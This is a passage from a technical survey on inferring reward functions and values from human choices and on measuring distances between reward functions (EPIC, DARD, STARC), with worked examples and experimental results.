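Suppose people compare regret, but the learner assumes they compare sums of reward. The learner can match their preferences exactly by giving each step towards the goal a reward of 0 and each step away a reward of −2, although the true reward is −1 in both directions. It has then mistaken someone who wants to arrive soon for someone who dislikes moving away from the goal for its own sake. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the effects of this mistake.

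In this example, the learned and true rewards differ only by potential shaping, so the best route is the same. But comparing the total rewards of equally long clips also can't show whether a constant has been added to every step, and such a constant can change the best behaviour when the task can vary in length. Knox and colleagues point out that changing the reward from −1 to +1 per step would leave the predicted preferences the same, but the best policy would be to avoid the goal forever.

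In another of their examples, a car speeds towards a wall in one clip but hasn't hit it yet. In the other clip, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip, although only the scrape has reduced the reward so far. A learner that compares the clips' total rewards can fit this preference only by assigning a higher total to the scrape than to speeding towards the wall without a scratch.

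Knox and colleagues came close to giving real people a known set of values. They taught participants a delivery game in which every outcome was worth a set number of dollars, such as +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep and −1 for an ordinary move. Participants then said which of two clips they preferred. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. Because they knew the reward function, they could separately test the rule for how people choose between clips.

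On held-out preferences, the average loss (the negative log-likelihood, so lower is better) was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. Regret fits better than summed reward, but neither rule predicts people's answers well. A model would get a loss of 0.57 by giving every recorded answer a probability of about 57%.

When the researchers learned a reward function from about 18 to 90 of these preferences, the regret rule led to a nearly optimal policy more often than the summed-reward rule. With about 180 or more, both rules always did, although the regret rule usually still performed slightly better. So a learner with the wrong rule can find good behaviour if it has enough suitable data. But the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward rule, and without them that rule did worse than acting at random.

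Summed reward remains popular. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that using it simplifies learning and that much existing research builds on it.

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so we need to know how much a given error in the model distorts the learned values. *Human irrationality* gives an example of a large error. A short-sighted agent goes to a nearby reward because it doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a better one farther away. A learner that assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

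Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) present a pessimistic result and an optimistic one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. The pessimistic result applies to continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of recorded actions, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts but whose reward function the learner gets badly wrong. This person differs from the model only in being much more likely to take the exact actions that were recorded. Those actions are such a small fraction of everything the person could do that the overall difference in behaviour is tiny. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist.

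The optimistic result is a limit on the average error:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the person and the model

Here c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. If c is above zero, a better model of the person guarantees a tighter limit on the error. The theorem requires c to be above zero for every state and action, which is a strong condition. A choice between two routes can meet it with one unknown weight, but not with two, because some change to both weights would then leave the probabilities the same.

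The experiments used small grid worlds and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The data came from simulated people who overestimated their control or cared too much about the near future, and from 10 real people, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the model of the player improved, and a small modelling error never caused a large reward error. However, each experiment had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad.

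Skalse and Abate (2024) are less optimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, leave open how often the condition on c holds, and measure errors by a squared distance that is a poor guide to how two reward functions rank policies. Using a STARC distance, they prove that a tiny error in the observed policy can lead to a reward function that ranks policies in almost the reverse of the correct order. This can happen because an agent with very weak preferences acts nearly at random, as does an agent with the opposite preferences, so a small error in the data is enough to confuse the two.

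They also prove that an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate can have a large effect, because a shaping term for one discount rate contains a bonus for certain states at another, as in the earlier example with two agents. If an agent with a discount rate of 0.90 is indifferent between all its options, but the learner assumes a rate of 0.91, the learner may attribute to the agent a bonus of 10 for every visit to a bridge with a potential of 1,000.

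Skalse and Abate study the worst case, so the two papers don't contradict each other. Hong and colleagues' guarantee for discount rates is also weak in practice. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and these two discount rates, their formula limits the divergence between the person and the model to 8.9. A model that picks among the four actions at random diverges by only 1.4, even from a person who always takes the same action.

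A fixed grounding rules out many of the worst cases, as it does with shaping. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward function has to be among those that remain.

### Rare errors that optimisation makes common

Suppose a learner scores 1,000 routes that are equally common in the test data. Its scores are off by 0.01 for 999 of them. The last route is a forest track with a true total of −4, which the learner scores at −1. The average error is only 0.013. If the learner ranks all the other routes correctly, it ranks at least 99.8% of random pairs correctly.

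This error would hardly affect an app that predicts which of two random routes a driver will prefer. But if the best route has a true total of −1.8, an app that recommends the route with the highest learned score would recommend the forest track every time. The driver would lose 2.2 per trip, about 170 times the average error.

Skalse and colleagues point out in their work on STARC that a test set can show that a reward function is accurate on data like the test data, but optimising the function changes which situations come up.

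A short argument shows how large the loss can be. Let ε be the average error in the test data and p the share of the data that the rarest option makes up. Call the best route a and the recommended route b. The app recommends b because its learned score is at least as high as that of a, so the loss can't exceed the two errors combined:

loss = true total of a − true total of b ≤ error on a + error on b ≤ ε / p

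The last step holds because each route makes up at least a share p of the data, so large errors on either route would raise the average error. In the example, the limit is 0.013 / 0.001 = 13. If the app instead chose among five routes that each made up at least 10% of the data, the same average error could leave the driver at most 0.13 worse off.

Low test error is therefore enough if every option the program might choose appears often enough in the test data, relative to the size of the error. This is hard for long sequences of decisions. A trip with 20 junctions and two ways to turn at each has over a million possible routes, and no realistic data set would cover them all.

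The loss is much easier to limit if a route's score is the sum of its road segments' scores. The same limit then holds with ε as the average error per segment and p as the share of the rarest segment, provided no route uses a segment twice. With 714 equally common segments, the loss can't exceed 714 times the average error per segment.

If the grounding is right and only the weights are slightly off, the risk is smaller still. Suppose the learner estimates an efficiency weight of 0.60 instead of 0.67, and no two routes differ by more than 3 on either value. It then misjudges the difference between any two routes by at most about 0.4, so the loss from choosing the wrong one can't exceed that. The error is greatest when one route saves a lot of time but uses a lot more fuel, which may be rare in everyday choices.

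In Tien and colleagues' experiments, the reward function learned for a reaching robot correctly rated trajectories with a folded arm below successful ones. But it rated a folded arm that spun very fast above both, and the robot spun at speeds that the learner had not seen in training.

Higher test accuracy didn't reliably lead to better robot behaviour either. Some reward functions that predicted 99.5% of held-out preferences correctly produced worse behaviour than others that predicted 98.5% and had learned from less data. When the simulated judges chose with Boltzmann noise, or skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect judges, but the robots behaved far worse.

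Tien and colleagues tried to keep the robot close to the situations in the training data by penalizing it for straying from them, but performance got even worse because the robot exploited the penalty too. They think other versions of the idea might work. Another option is to collect new comparisons as the robot learns, similar to what Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose for value systems.

### Right choices, wrong account of the decision

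A model may also predict someone's choices without describing how they make them. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* argues that, in moral decisions, reaching judgements in the same way as a person can matter even more than reaching the same judgements.

Cousins and colleagues tested this with simulated people whose rules they knew. One simulated person chooses which of two patients gets a kidney. Patients get one point each for gaining more years of life than the other patient, having any dependents, and having waited more than six years. The simulated person then adds random noise to the difference in points and gives the kidney to the patient who is ahead.

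The researchers generated 1,000 choices and fitted several models. Their model, which can represent thresholds, predicted 76% of held-out choices. Logistic regression, a weighted sum without thresholds, predicted 74%, and a decision tree predicted 68%. Only the researchers' model clearly showed the thresholds for dependents and waiting time. The two-point difference between this correct model and logistic regression is about as large as the random error in a single test on 300 choices, so comparing accuracy on one such test could easily fail to distinguish them.

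The difference matters when someone interprets the weights. This simulated person has no fixed weight per year of waiting. A weighted sum fitted to their choices would give waiting time a weight near zero if every patient in the survey had waited between seven and twelve years, but a large weight if the patients had waited between four and eight. Either model could predict choices well within its own survey, but a researcher who compared the two weights would conclude that the person's values had changed.

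The results for one real participant in the kidney study were similar. Cousins and colleagues' model predicted 78% of this person's choices, compared with 76% for logistic regression. In their model, having one dependent instead of none mattered much more than having two instead of one, and extra years of life mattered only if a patient had no dependents. Logistic regression showed only that dependents and alcohol were important and that past crimes were not.

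Nobody knows how this participant decided, so a two-point advantage is weak evidence for the more detailed account. Cousins and colleagues also assume that people follow certain rules, such as ignoring the order in which they see two patients. They acknowledge that real people sometimes break these rules, so the model may describe an idealised version of a person's reasoning. Further studies could test whether people recognise themselves in it.

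Interviews can provide evidence that is missing from people's choices, although people may not describe their own reasoning accurately. In the 20 interviews about kidney decisions, four people changed their opinions as they talked and six expressed uncertainty about their judgements, neither of which would appear in a model of their final choices.

Uncertainty is also easy to lose when a program has to pick a side. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' decisions about who should get a kidney with people's. The models' priorities differed starkly from people's, and the models rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose to flip a coin. Training on a few examples often brought their decisions closer to people's and improved their use of indecision. This is useful, but a closer match in decisions does not show that a model weighs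 the patients' features as people do.

### When prediction is enough

Not everyone needs to know a person's true values. Skalse and Abate point out that someone who wants a machine to imitate an expert can use any reward function that helps the machine do so, even if it doesn't match the expert's real aims.

Hong and colleagues explain that a programmer would infer rewards instead of copying behaviour because a reward function lets a machine find good behaviour in environments the programmer doesn't know in advance. This advantage largely disappears if the environment won't change. Cousins and colleagues, who argue for modelling people's reasoning, accept that accurate prediction may be enough for online recommendations.

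Another reason to focus on prediction is that researchers can check predictions against recorded choices, but can rarely check claims about someone's real weights or reasoning. A model that only predicts choices also makes fewer claims, so it has fewer ways to be wrong. The limit on losses derived above supports this view for familiar options, because a program that chooses only among common options can't lose much if its scores are accurate on average.

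| Use | Is accurate prediction enough? |
| --- | --- |
| Forecasting how many drivers will take the highway next month | Yes, if the roads, prices and drivers stay much the same |
| Forecasting what drivers will do after a new road opens | Only if the tests included similar changes |
| Suggesting one of a few familiar routes | Usually, if people's past choices served them well |
| Planning new routes or negotiating for someone | No, because the program may seek out options that the model misjudges |
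| Reporting how much people care about time or fuel | No, because different weights can predict the same choices |
| Making or justifying moral decisions for someone | No, if people expect the reasons to match their own |

Giving good advice requires knowing more about a person than predicting their choices does, even when the options are familiar. If a driver takes the highway mainly out of habit, an app should account for the habit when predicting the driver's route. But if the app also recommends the highway because of that habit, the advice may be bad, and the app's record of correct predictions won't reveal this.

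## The EPIC distance between reward functions

In a simulation, researchers know the true reward function, so they can compare the learned function with it directly instead of testing predicted choices. This comparison can cover situations that never came up in the recorded choices. Simply subtracting one function from the other can give badly misleading answers.

### Why subtraction misleads

Suppose an agent moves between two states, A and B, and at each step chooses which one to enter, including the one it is in. It gets a reward of 1 for entering B and 0 for entering A, so it should always choose B. Here are its reward function and two others:

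| Transition | Original | Shaped | Reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | 10 | −1 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| B to B | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The shaped function adds potential shaping with a discount rate of 0.9, a potential of 0 for A and a potential of 10 for B. This adds 9 to the reward for moving from A to B, subtracts 10 for moving back, and subtracts 1 for staying in B. Shaping never changes the best behaviour, so the agent should still always choose B, whereas under the reversed function it should always choose A.

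The root mean square difference between the original and the shaped function is 6.7, compared with only 1.4 between the original and the reversed function, even though the shaped function is equivalent to the original and the reversed one is its opposite. Changes of scale can mislead in the same way, as noted earlier.

### How EPIC works

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a distance that ignores shaping and scale, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first rewrites each reward function in a standard form without shaping, a step called canonicalisation, and then measures how strongly the two results correlate.

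**Canonicalisation.** Let M(s) be the average reward for leaving state s with a random action and arriving in a random next state, and let M̄ be the average of M(s) over random states. The canonicalised reward is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γM̄

To see why this removes shaping, suppose someone has added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward function, and let Φ̄ be the average potential. Each term of the formula changes as follows:

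| Term | Change caused by shaping |
| --- | --- |
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γM(s′) | γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s′) |
| −M(s) | Φ(s) − γΦ̄ |
| −γM̄ | γΦ̄ − γ²Φ̄ |

The changes add up to zero. The term γM(s′) cancels the potential of the state the agent enters, −M(s) cancels the potential of the state it leaves, and −γM̄ cancels the remaining constants. This works for any distribution of random states, as long as the starting states and the next states are both drawn from it.

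In the two-state example, with all four transitions equally likely, the shaped function has M(A) = 5, M(B) = −5 and M̄ = 0. Its canonicalised reward for moving from A to B is therefore

10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5

The original function has M(A) = M(B) = M̄ = 0.5, so canonicalisation just subtracts 0.5 from every reward. Both functions end up the same:

| Transition | Original, canonicalised | Shaped, canonicalised |
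| --- | --- | --- |
| A to A | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A to B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B to A | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B to B | 0.5 | 0.5 |

**Pearson distance.** EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonicalised functions over a sample of transitions and converts it to a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Multiplying either function by a positive constant, such as 100, does not change their correlation or the distance between them. The distance is 0 if the functions correlate perfectly, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. The original and shaped functions have a correlation of 0.71 and a distance of 0.38 before canonicalisation, and a distance of 0 after it. The distance between the original and the reversed function is 1.

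The square root makes small departures from perfect correlation look large. A correlation of 0.99 gives a distance of 0.07, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.22.

Skalse and colleagues explain the formula geometrically. They represent each canonicalised function as an arrow with one coordinate per transition, weighted by how often that transition comes up. ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, and EPIC is half the distance between their tips after both arrows are scaled to length 1.

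Canonicalisation makes no difference when both reward functions depend only on the state the agent enters, because it then subtracts a constant from each, which doesn't change their correlation. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses a shortcut of this kind, scoring predicted rewards by their correlation with the true ones without canonicalising them first.

Adding a constant to every reward also doesn't change the EPIC distance. This is harmless in the setting Gleave and colleagues assume, where agents act forever and discount future rewards, because the constant changes every policy's total by the same amount. But if reaching a goal ends the task, a constant can change which policy is best. Researchers can handle this by treating the goal as a state where the agent stays forever and earns no reward, and by including that state in the samples.

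### Choosing the samples

The user of EPIC has to choose three distributions: one over states and one over actions for the averages in the canonicalisation step, and one over transitions for the correlation. Gleave and colleagues call the last one the coverage distribution.

They recommend broad distributions for the averages. If one reward is wrong by some amount, M(s) is wrong too, and the error spreads to other transitions. They prove that an error of λ in the reward for moving from x to x′ with action u changes the shaping that canonicalisation adds by at most

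λ × (1 + γ × probability of x) × probability of u × probability of x′

Suppose the reward for taking action u in state x and reaching state x′ is wrong by 1. With 100 equally likely states, four equally likely actions and a discount rate of 0.9, this error changes the canonicalized reward that EPIC computes for any other transition by at most about 0.0025. If x, u and x′ each had a probability of one half, the same error could change it by 0.36.

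The coverage distribution determines which disagreements between the two functions count. The rewards for a state don't affect the distance if neither this distribution nor the distribution over states includes that state. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all plausible transitions but taking few samples of impossible ones.

The averages still include impossible transitions, because EPIC draws the next state at random, without regard to where the action would lead. Gleave and colleagues did this on purpose, since a transition that is impossible in training may be possible where the agent is later used. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward function can be inaccurate on transitions unlike its training data.

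In large environments, researchers estimate the distance from samples. Gleave and colleagues made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds on a simple task, using 4,096 transitions and 4,096 samples for the averages. The 95% confidence intervals were at most 0.023 wide.

### What EPIC says about value weights

Gleave and colleagues do not discuss value weights, but a formula for them follows from EPIC's definition. Suppose two value systems share a grounding and differ only in their weights, w and v. Each system's reward function is then a weighted sum of the same value rewards. Canonicalisation only adds and averages, so it makes no difference whether we canonicalise the sum or canonicalise each value's rewards first and then add them. The correlation is therefore

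ρ = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw × vᵀΣv)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the values' canonicalised rewards over the coverage distribution. It shows how much each value's reward varies across transitions and which values' rewards vary together. The distance between two sets of weights therefore depends on the environment and the samples as well as the weights.

With two values of equal variance, the formula gives these distances:

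| Weights compared | Values uncorrelated | Values correlated at 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| (2/3, 1/3) and (1/2, 1/2) | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| (2/3, 1/3) and (0, 1) | 0.53 | 0.11 |

A researcher can't tell from the EPIC distance alone which error the learner made. A distance of 0.16 can mean that the learner inferred equal weights for a driver whose weights are 2/3 and 1/3, or, if the two values are highly correlated, that it gave all the weight to the wrong value.

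A learned value system can have a good EPIC distance score and badly wrong weights, because EPIC compares only the rewards for sampled transitions, and these hardly change when weight moves between two highly correlated values. The learner in Roadworld made this kind of error.

A low distance may not even show that the learner found out anything about the driver. The last row of the table compares the driver's weights with the worst possible guess, which puts all the weight on sustainability. If the values are correlated at 0.95, this guess is only 0.11 away, so every other guess is at least as close. Researchers should therefore report the distance between the true weights and a default guess, such as equal weights.

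Suppose a driver cares only about time, but the learner concludes that they care only about fuel. In a city where the fast roads also save fuel, so that the two rewards have a correlation of 0.95, the EPIC distance between them is 0.16. The driver then moves to a region where the fastest roads are motorways, on which cars burn a lot of fuel. The distance rises to 0.71 if the correlation there is zero, and to 0.87 if it is −0.5, even though neither the driver's weights nor the learned ones have changed.

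Researchers can anticipate this problem without collecting new choices. If they know how the values vary in the new region, they can put the new covariance matrix into the formula and recalculate. They can also try a matrix with no correlations to see how much a good score depends on values that happen to move together.

The distance also depends on how much each value varies. If the standard deviation of sustainability is a tenth that of efficiency and the two are uncorrelated, the distance between (2/3, 1/3) and (1/2, 1/2) drops from 0.16 to 0.02. An error in the weight of a value that hardly varies has little effect on the distance until the agent reaches a place where that value does vary.

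A distance of exactly zero can be more informative. If no value's canonicalised rewards are a weighted sum of the others', the distance is zero only when the two sets of weights match. The cyclist's "height gained" does not meet this condition. Without discounting, it is pure shaping, so canonicalisation reduces it to zero everywhere and its weight does not affect the distance.

The formula requires a shared grounding. If the learner has also learned the grounding, errors in the scores add to the distance, so the distance can be above zero even when the weights are exactly right.

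### What the distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues proved that the EPIC distance between two bounded reward functions stays the same if we multiply either one by a positive number or add shaping with a bounded potential to it, as long as the shaping uses the same discount rate as EPIC. The distance is always between 0 and 1.

EPIC is a pseudometric, so it follows the usual rules of distance except that different functions can have a distance of zero. One of these rules is that the distance between two functions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. If the true reward function is slow to compute, researchers can therefore build a faster substitute once and compare learned functions with that. If the substitute is within 0.05 of the true function, a learned function 0.10 from the substitute is at most 0.15 from the true one.

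The second theorem limits regret, the true reward an agent loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward function. For a true function R and a learned function R̂,

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × EPIC(R, R̂) / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the root mean square of the true rewards. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a discount rate γ below 1. K has to be large enough that, at every time step, neither the best policy for R nor the best policy for R̂ makes any transition more than K times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution.

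The proof has three steps:

1. After canonicalising both functions and scaling them to the same size, the average gap between their rewards is at most twice the EPIC distance.
2. A policy may concentrate on transitions where the gap is large. Its total reward under the two functions can therefore differ by up to K/(1 − γ) times the average gap. The best policy for the wrong function loses at most twice this amount.
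3. Converting the loss back to the original units multiplies it by at most 4‖R‖.

Multiplying the factors 2, 2 and 4 gives the 16 in the formula.

The first step requires the coverage distribution to match the distributions used for the averages. A sample of real trajectories usually doesn't meet this requirement, because the next state in a trajectory depends on the current one. Skalse and colleagues note that Gleave and colleagues left this requirement somewhat ambiguous.

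The limit is loose even in the two-state example. Each of the four transitions makes up a quarter of the samples, so K is 4. The root mean square of the rewards is 0.71, and dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the limit by 10. The limit comes to about 453 times the distance. But the agent can't lose more than 10, the difference between always entering B and never entering it. The theorem therefore adds nothing unless the distance is below 0.022, which requires a correlation above 0.999. K can be much higher in larger environments, up to 40,000 with uniform samples, 100 states and four actions.

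The theorem is still useful because it shows that regret must approach zero as the distance does. Gleave and colleagues prove the same result for continuous environments, provided that similar transitions have similar rewards and that the coverage distribution includes every region.

The regret theorem also applies to environments the learner has never seen, but its limit on regret can be too high to be useful there, as in the example of the driver who moves. If two values almost always rise and fall together in the samples, transitions that separate them are rare. A policy that often uses such transitions in the new region requires a large K, which raises the limit.

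A large EPIC distance does not guarantee high regret. If an environment moves the agent to a random state regardless of its action, all policies get the same average reward, so regret is zero however far apart the reward functions are. A large distance therefore shows only that the learned function could cause losses in some environment.

### Tests against two simpler distances

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two other methods that they devised as baselines.

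**Episode Return Correlation (ERC)** computes the total reward of many trajectories under each function and takes the Pearson distance between the totals. It is simple and handles shaping well if all trajectories start in the same state, but it can fail badly if there are several starting states. Adding the same large potential for one starting state to both functions makes their totals correlate almost perfectly, while adding opposite potentials makes the correlation almost perfectly negative.

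**Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC)** shapes and rescales one function to bring it as close as possible to the other, then measures the remaining difference. It rescales only one because shrinking both towards zero would bring any two functions arbitrarily close. The result can therefore depend on which function it adjusts. Suppose there are two states, and an agent always stays in the one where it starts. One function gives the states rewards of 0 and 2, and the other gives both a reward of 1. Without discounting, NPEC gives 0.5 if it adjusts the first function and 1 if it adjusts the second.

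The first test used reward functions written by hand. In a task where an agent accelerates along a line towards a target, one function gave a reward only at the target, and another was a shaped version of it, so the true distance between them is zero. EPIC's estimate was below 0.001, but NPEC gave 0.58, because its search did not find the closest version, and ERC gave 0.56, because the starting position was random. NPEC also took more than eight hours for 25 comparisons. Training policies on the reward functions would have taken about four hours.

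EPIC also detected a difference that a test of behaviour could miss. On a small grid, two reward functions lead to the same best path if every move succeeds, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for one of them incurs a penalty of 1 to avoid squares with a penalty of 4.

ERC did better in one case. For a simulated hopping robot, the EPIC distance between rewards for running and for backflips was about 0.71, whatever direction of movement they rewarded. The ERC distance was smaller when both rewarded movement in the same direction.

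**Learned reward functions.** The main test used a maze in which an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. The researchers learned reward functions from simulated data in four ways:

- regression on examples of the true reward
- comparisons between trajectories
- adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns a policy and a reward function together from an expert's behaviour, with a reward that depends only on the state
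- AIRL with a reward that depends on the state and the action

They also designed a reward function, Mirage, to make the distances misleading. It equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal.

They calculated each EPIC distance with samples from an agent that moved at random, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each reward function and measured their true reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

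| Reward function | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | True reward, same maze | True reward, new maze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
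| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

With all three kinds of samples, EPIC clearly separated the two learned functions that led to good policies from the two that didn't. The baselines' results depended much more on the samples. Measured by NPEC, the state-only AIRL function was 96 times as far from the truth as the function learned from comparisons when the samples came from the random agent, but only twice as far when they came from the expert. For ERC, the ratio fell from 22 to about 1.5.

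The test is weaker evidence about small differences in distance. The function learned from comparisons was further from the true reward than the one learned by regression, but it led to better policies in the new maze, better even than those trained on the true reward. With four learned functions in two groups that are far apart, the test can't show whether a distance of 0.05 is better than one of 0.10.

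The policies that AIRL learned alongside its reward functions scored well in the original maze (−5.4 and −5.1). Someone who watched only those policies would have concluded that AIRL had learned the right rewards. The reward functions failed only when the researchers used them to train new policies, which explored other parts of the maze.

Mirage had the opposite problem. Its distance was only 0.00005 with samples from the expert, who never went near the mirage, but policies trained on it did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned function. Like the error on the forest track in the earlier example, this one is rare until training an agent makes it common. It showed up only with the mixed samples, because they came from an agent that often got around the wall and then wandered.

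Gleave and colleagues also tried deliberately poor samples. In one case, a randomly moving agent could not leave a tiny square that didn't include the goal. The distance for the regression function rose from 0.04 to 0.71, about the same as for the state-only AIRL function. They say the order of the four learned functions changed with only one of four poor sampling methods, but in their reported distances it changed with two.

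### Does a smaller distance lead to better behaviour?

Later studies give mixed evidence. Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments and calculated the regret exactly. They found a correlation of 0.78 between EPIC distance and regret. Their test was much broader than the maze, but random rewards may not resemble the errors of a real learner.

In *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022) used EPIC to choose which skill a simulated robot should use for a new task. The robot had first learned many skills, each with its own reward function. They selected the skill whose reward function had the smallest EPIC distance from the new task's, without trying any skill out. On a pushing task, the selected skill earned an average reward of 80, compared with 75 for the best method that tried skills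 first and 52 for a random skill. On a reaching task, it earned 96, slightly less than the 97 from trying ten evenly spaced skills.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found no such connection. It studies systems in which a language model writes reward functions for simulated robots, trains a policy on each, and revises the functions based on the results. On average, the model's functions were 0.2 to 0.45 away from the reference reward that came with each task, while random reward functions were 0.65 to 0.74 away. But among the model's functions, the rank correlation between distance and the trained policy's score was −0.08 on one set of tasks and 0.08 on the other. Revising the functions generally didn't bring them closer to the reference reward.

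This is consistent with the regret theorem, which concerns the best possible policies and is not very informative at distances of 0.2 or more. Training for a limited time often falls short of the best policy, and some reward functions are easier to learn from than others. The samples also came from a competent policy, so the distances could fail to reflect errors elsewhere, as happened with Mirage. EPIC may be good at separating reasonable reward functions from hopeless ones but poor at ranking the reasonable ones.

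Such distances are harder to use with real people, because researchers don't know the true reward function. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends them for data sets that include true rewards. When the true rewards are unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest that researchers could learn reward functions by several methods and look for clusters of functions that are close to one another. They argue that a large cluster is more likely to be right because several methods arrived at similar results. But similar results are only weak evidence if the methods share an assumption about how people choose. For example, if all of them assume that a driver has no habits, they may produce nearly the same wrong weights.

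## Reward distances that use the environment's dynamics

EPIC compares rewards even for moves that an agent could never make. Later distances reduce or avoid this problem by using the environment's dynamics, the rules that determine where each action can lead and how likely each outcome is. But their results apply mainly to the environment whose dynamics they use.

### Rewards for impossible moves

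The agent from the last section moves between states A and B and earns 1 for each step that ends in B. Suppose it can no longer move from B to A, so once it reaches B it has to stay there. A learned reward function matches the true one, except that it gives 4 instead of 0 for moving from B to A. The agent can never make that move, so the two functions rank all policies the same way.

If all four transitions are equally common in the samples, the EPIC distance between the functions is 0.56. Leaving the forbidden move out of the correlation reduces the distance only to 0.37, because the averages used for canonicalisation still include that move. If the learned function gives the forbidden move a reward of 100, the distance over all four transitions is 0.73, slightly more than the distance between two uncorrelated functions.

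Gleave and colleagues deliberately included physically impossible moves, but a learned reward function can assign them arbitrary rewards. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room.

### DARD

The same paper proposes the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). It keeps EPIC's Pearson distance but changes the canonicalisation step:

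C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here A is a random action, S′ is a state that the agent can reach from s, and S″ is a state that it can reach from s′. EPIC draws both states from the whole environment instead. Shaping still cancels out because the potentials it adds to the terms sum to zero.

The last term can still include impossible moves, because S″ is reachable from s′ but not necessarily from S′. On the one-way road, when DARD canonicalises the reward for staying in A, S′ can be B and S″ can be A, so the last term includes the forbidden move from B to A. If we draw the two states independently and correlate only the three possible transitions, the DARD distance between the true function and the one that gives the forbidden move a reward of 4 is 0.13. The distance should be zero, though 0.13 is much better than EPIC's 0.37.

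Skalse and colleagues prove the same point with an environment whose three states follow a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two reward functions that differ only on impossible transitions have a positive DARD distance in this environment, even though all policies do equally well. They add that nobody has proved a regret bound for DARD.

**Experiments.** The DARD paper tests the distance in two simulated tasks. In one, an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. In the other, a robot arm has to reach a target. The researchers measured how far several reward functions were from the true one, trained a policy on each function, and recorded how much true reward the policy earned. These are averages over five runs, with samples from an agent that acted at random:

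| Reward function | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: true reward | Arm: DARD | Arm: EPIC | Arm: true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward with shaping | 0.00 | 0.00 | 12.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 78.4 |
| The same, with random rewards for impossible moves | 0.00 | 0.64 | 12.2 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 83.4 |
| Learned by regression | 0.03 | 0.69 | 12.0 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 82.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.11 | 0.70 | 10.8 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 32.8 |

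In the balls task, the regression function led to a good policy, but its EPIC distance from the true reward was almost as large as that of an unrelated function. To check the cause, the researchers trained another regression function on randomly combined moves like those EPIC uses. Its EPIC distance was only 0.01.

The balls task favours DARD, because the researchers chose input features that they expected to give bad results on impossible moves. On the robot arm task, which is a fairer test, EPIC puts the function learned from comparisons slightly closer to the truth than the regression function, even though the policy trained on the comparison function earned less than half as much reward. DARD orders the two correctly, but by a margin of only about 0.01. Someone who saw distances of 0.05 and 0.06 would hardly expect such different policies.

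DARD needs a model of the environment, but the model can be learned. Replacing the true dynamics with a neural network's predictions changed most distances very little. A more serious limitation is that DARD works badly when all nearby moves earn almost the same reward, as happens when a robot acts in very small time steps. DARD then subtracts nearly equal numbers, and much of the difference can be noise in the learned reward function.

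### How STARC works

DARD removes shaping but not redistribution, the other change that affects no policy's expected reward in a given environment. Skalse and colleagues designed STARC distances to remove both. The calculation has three steps:

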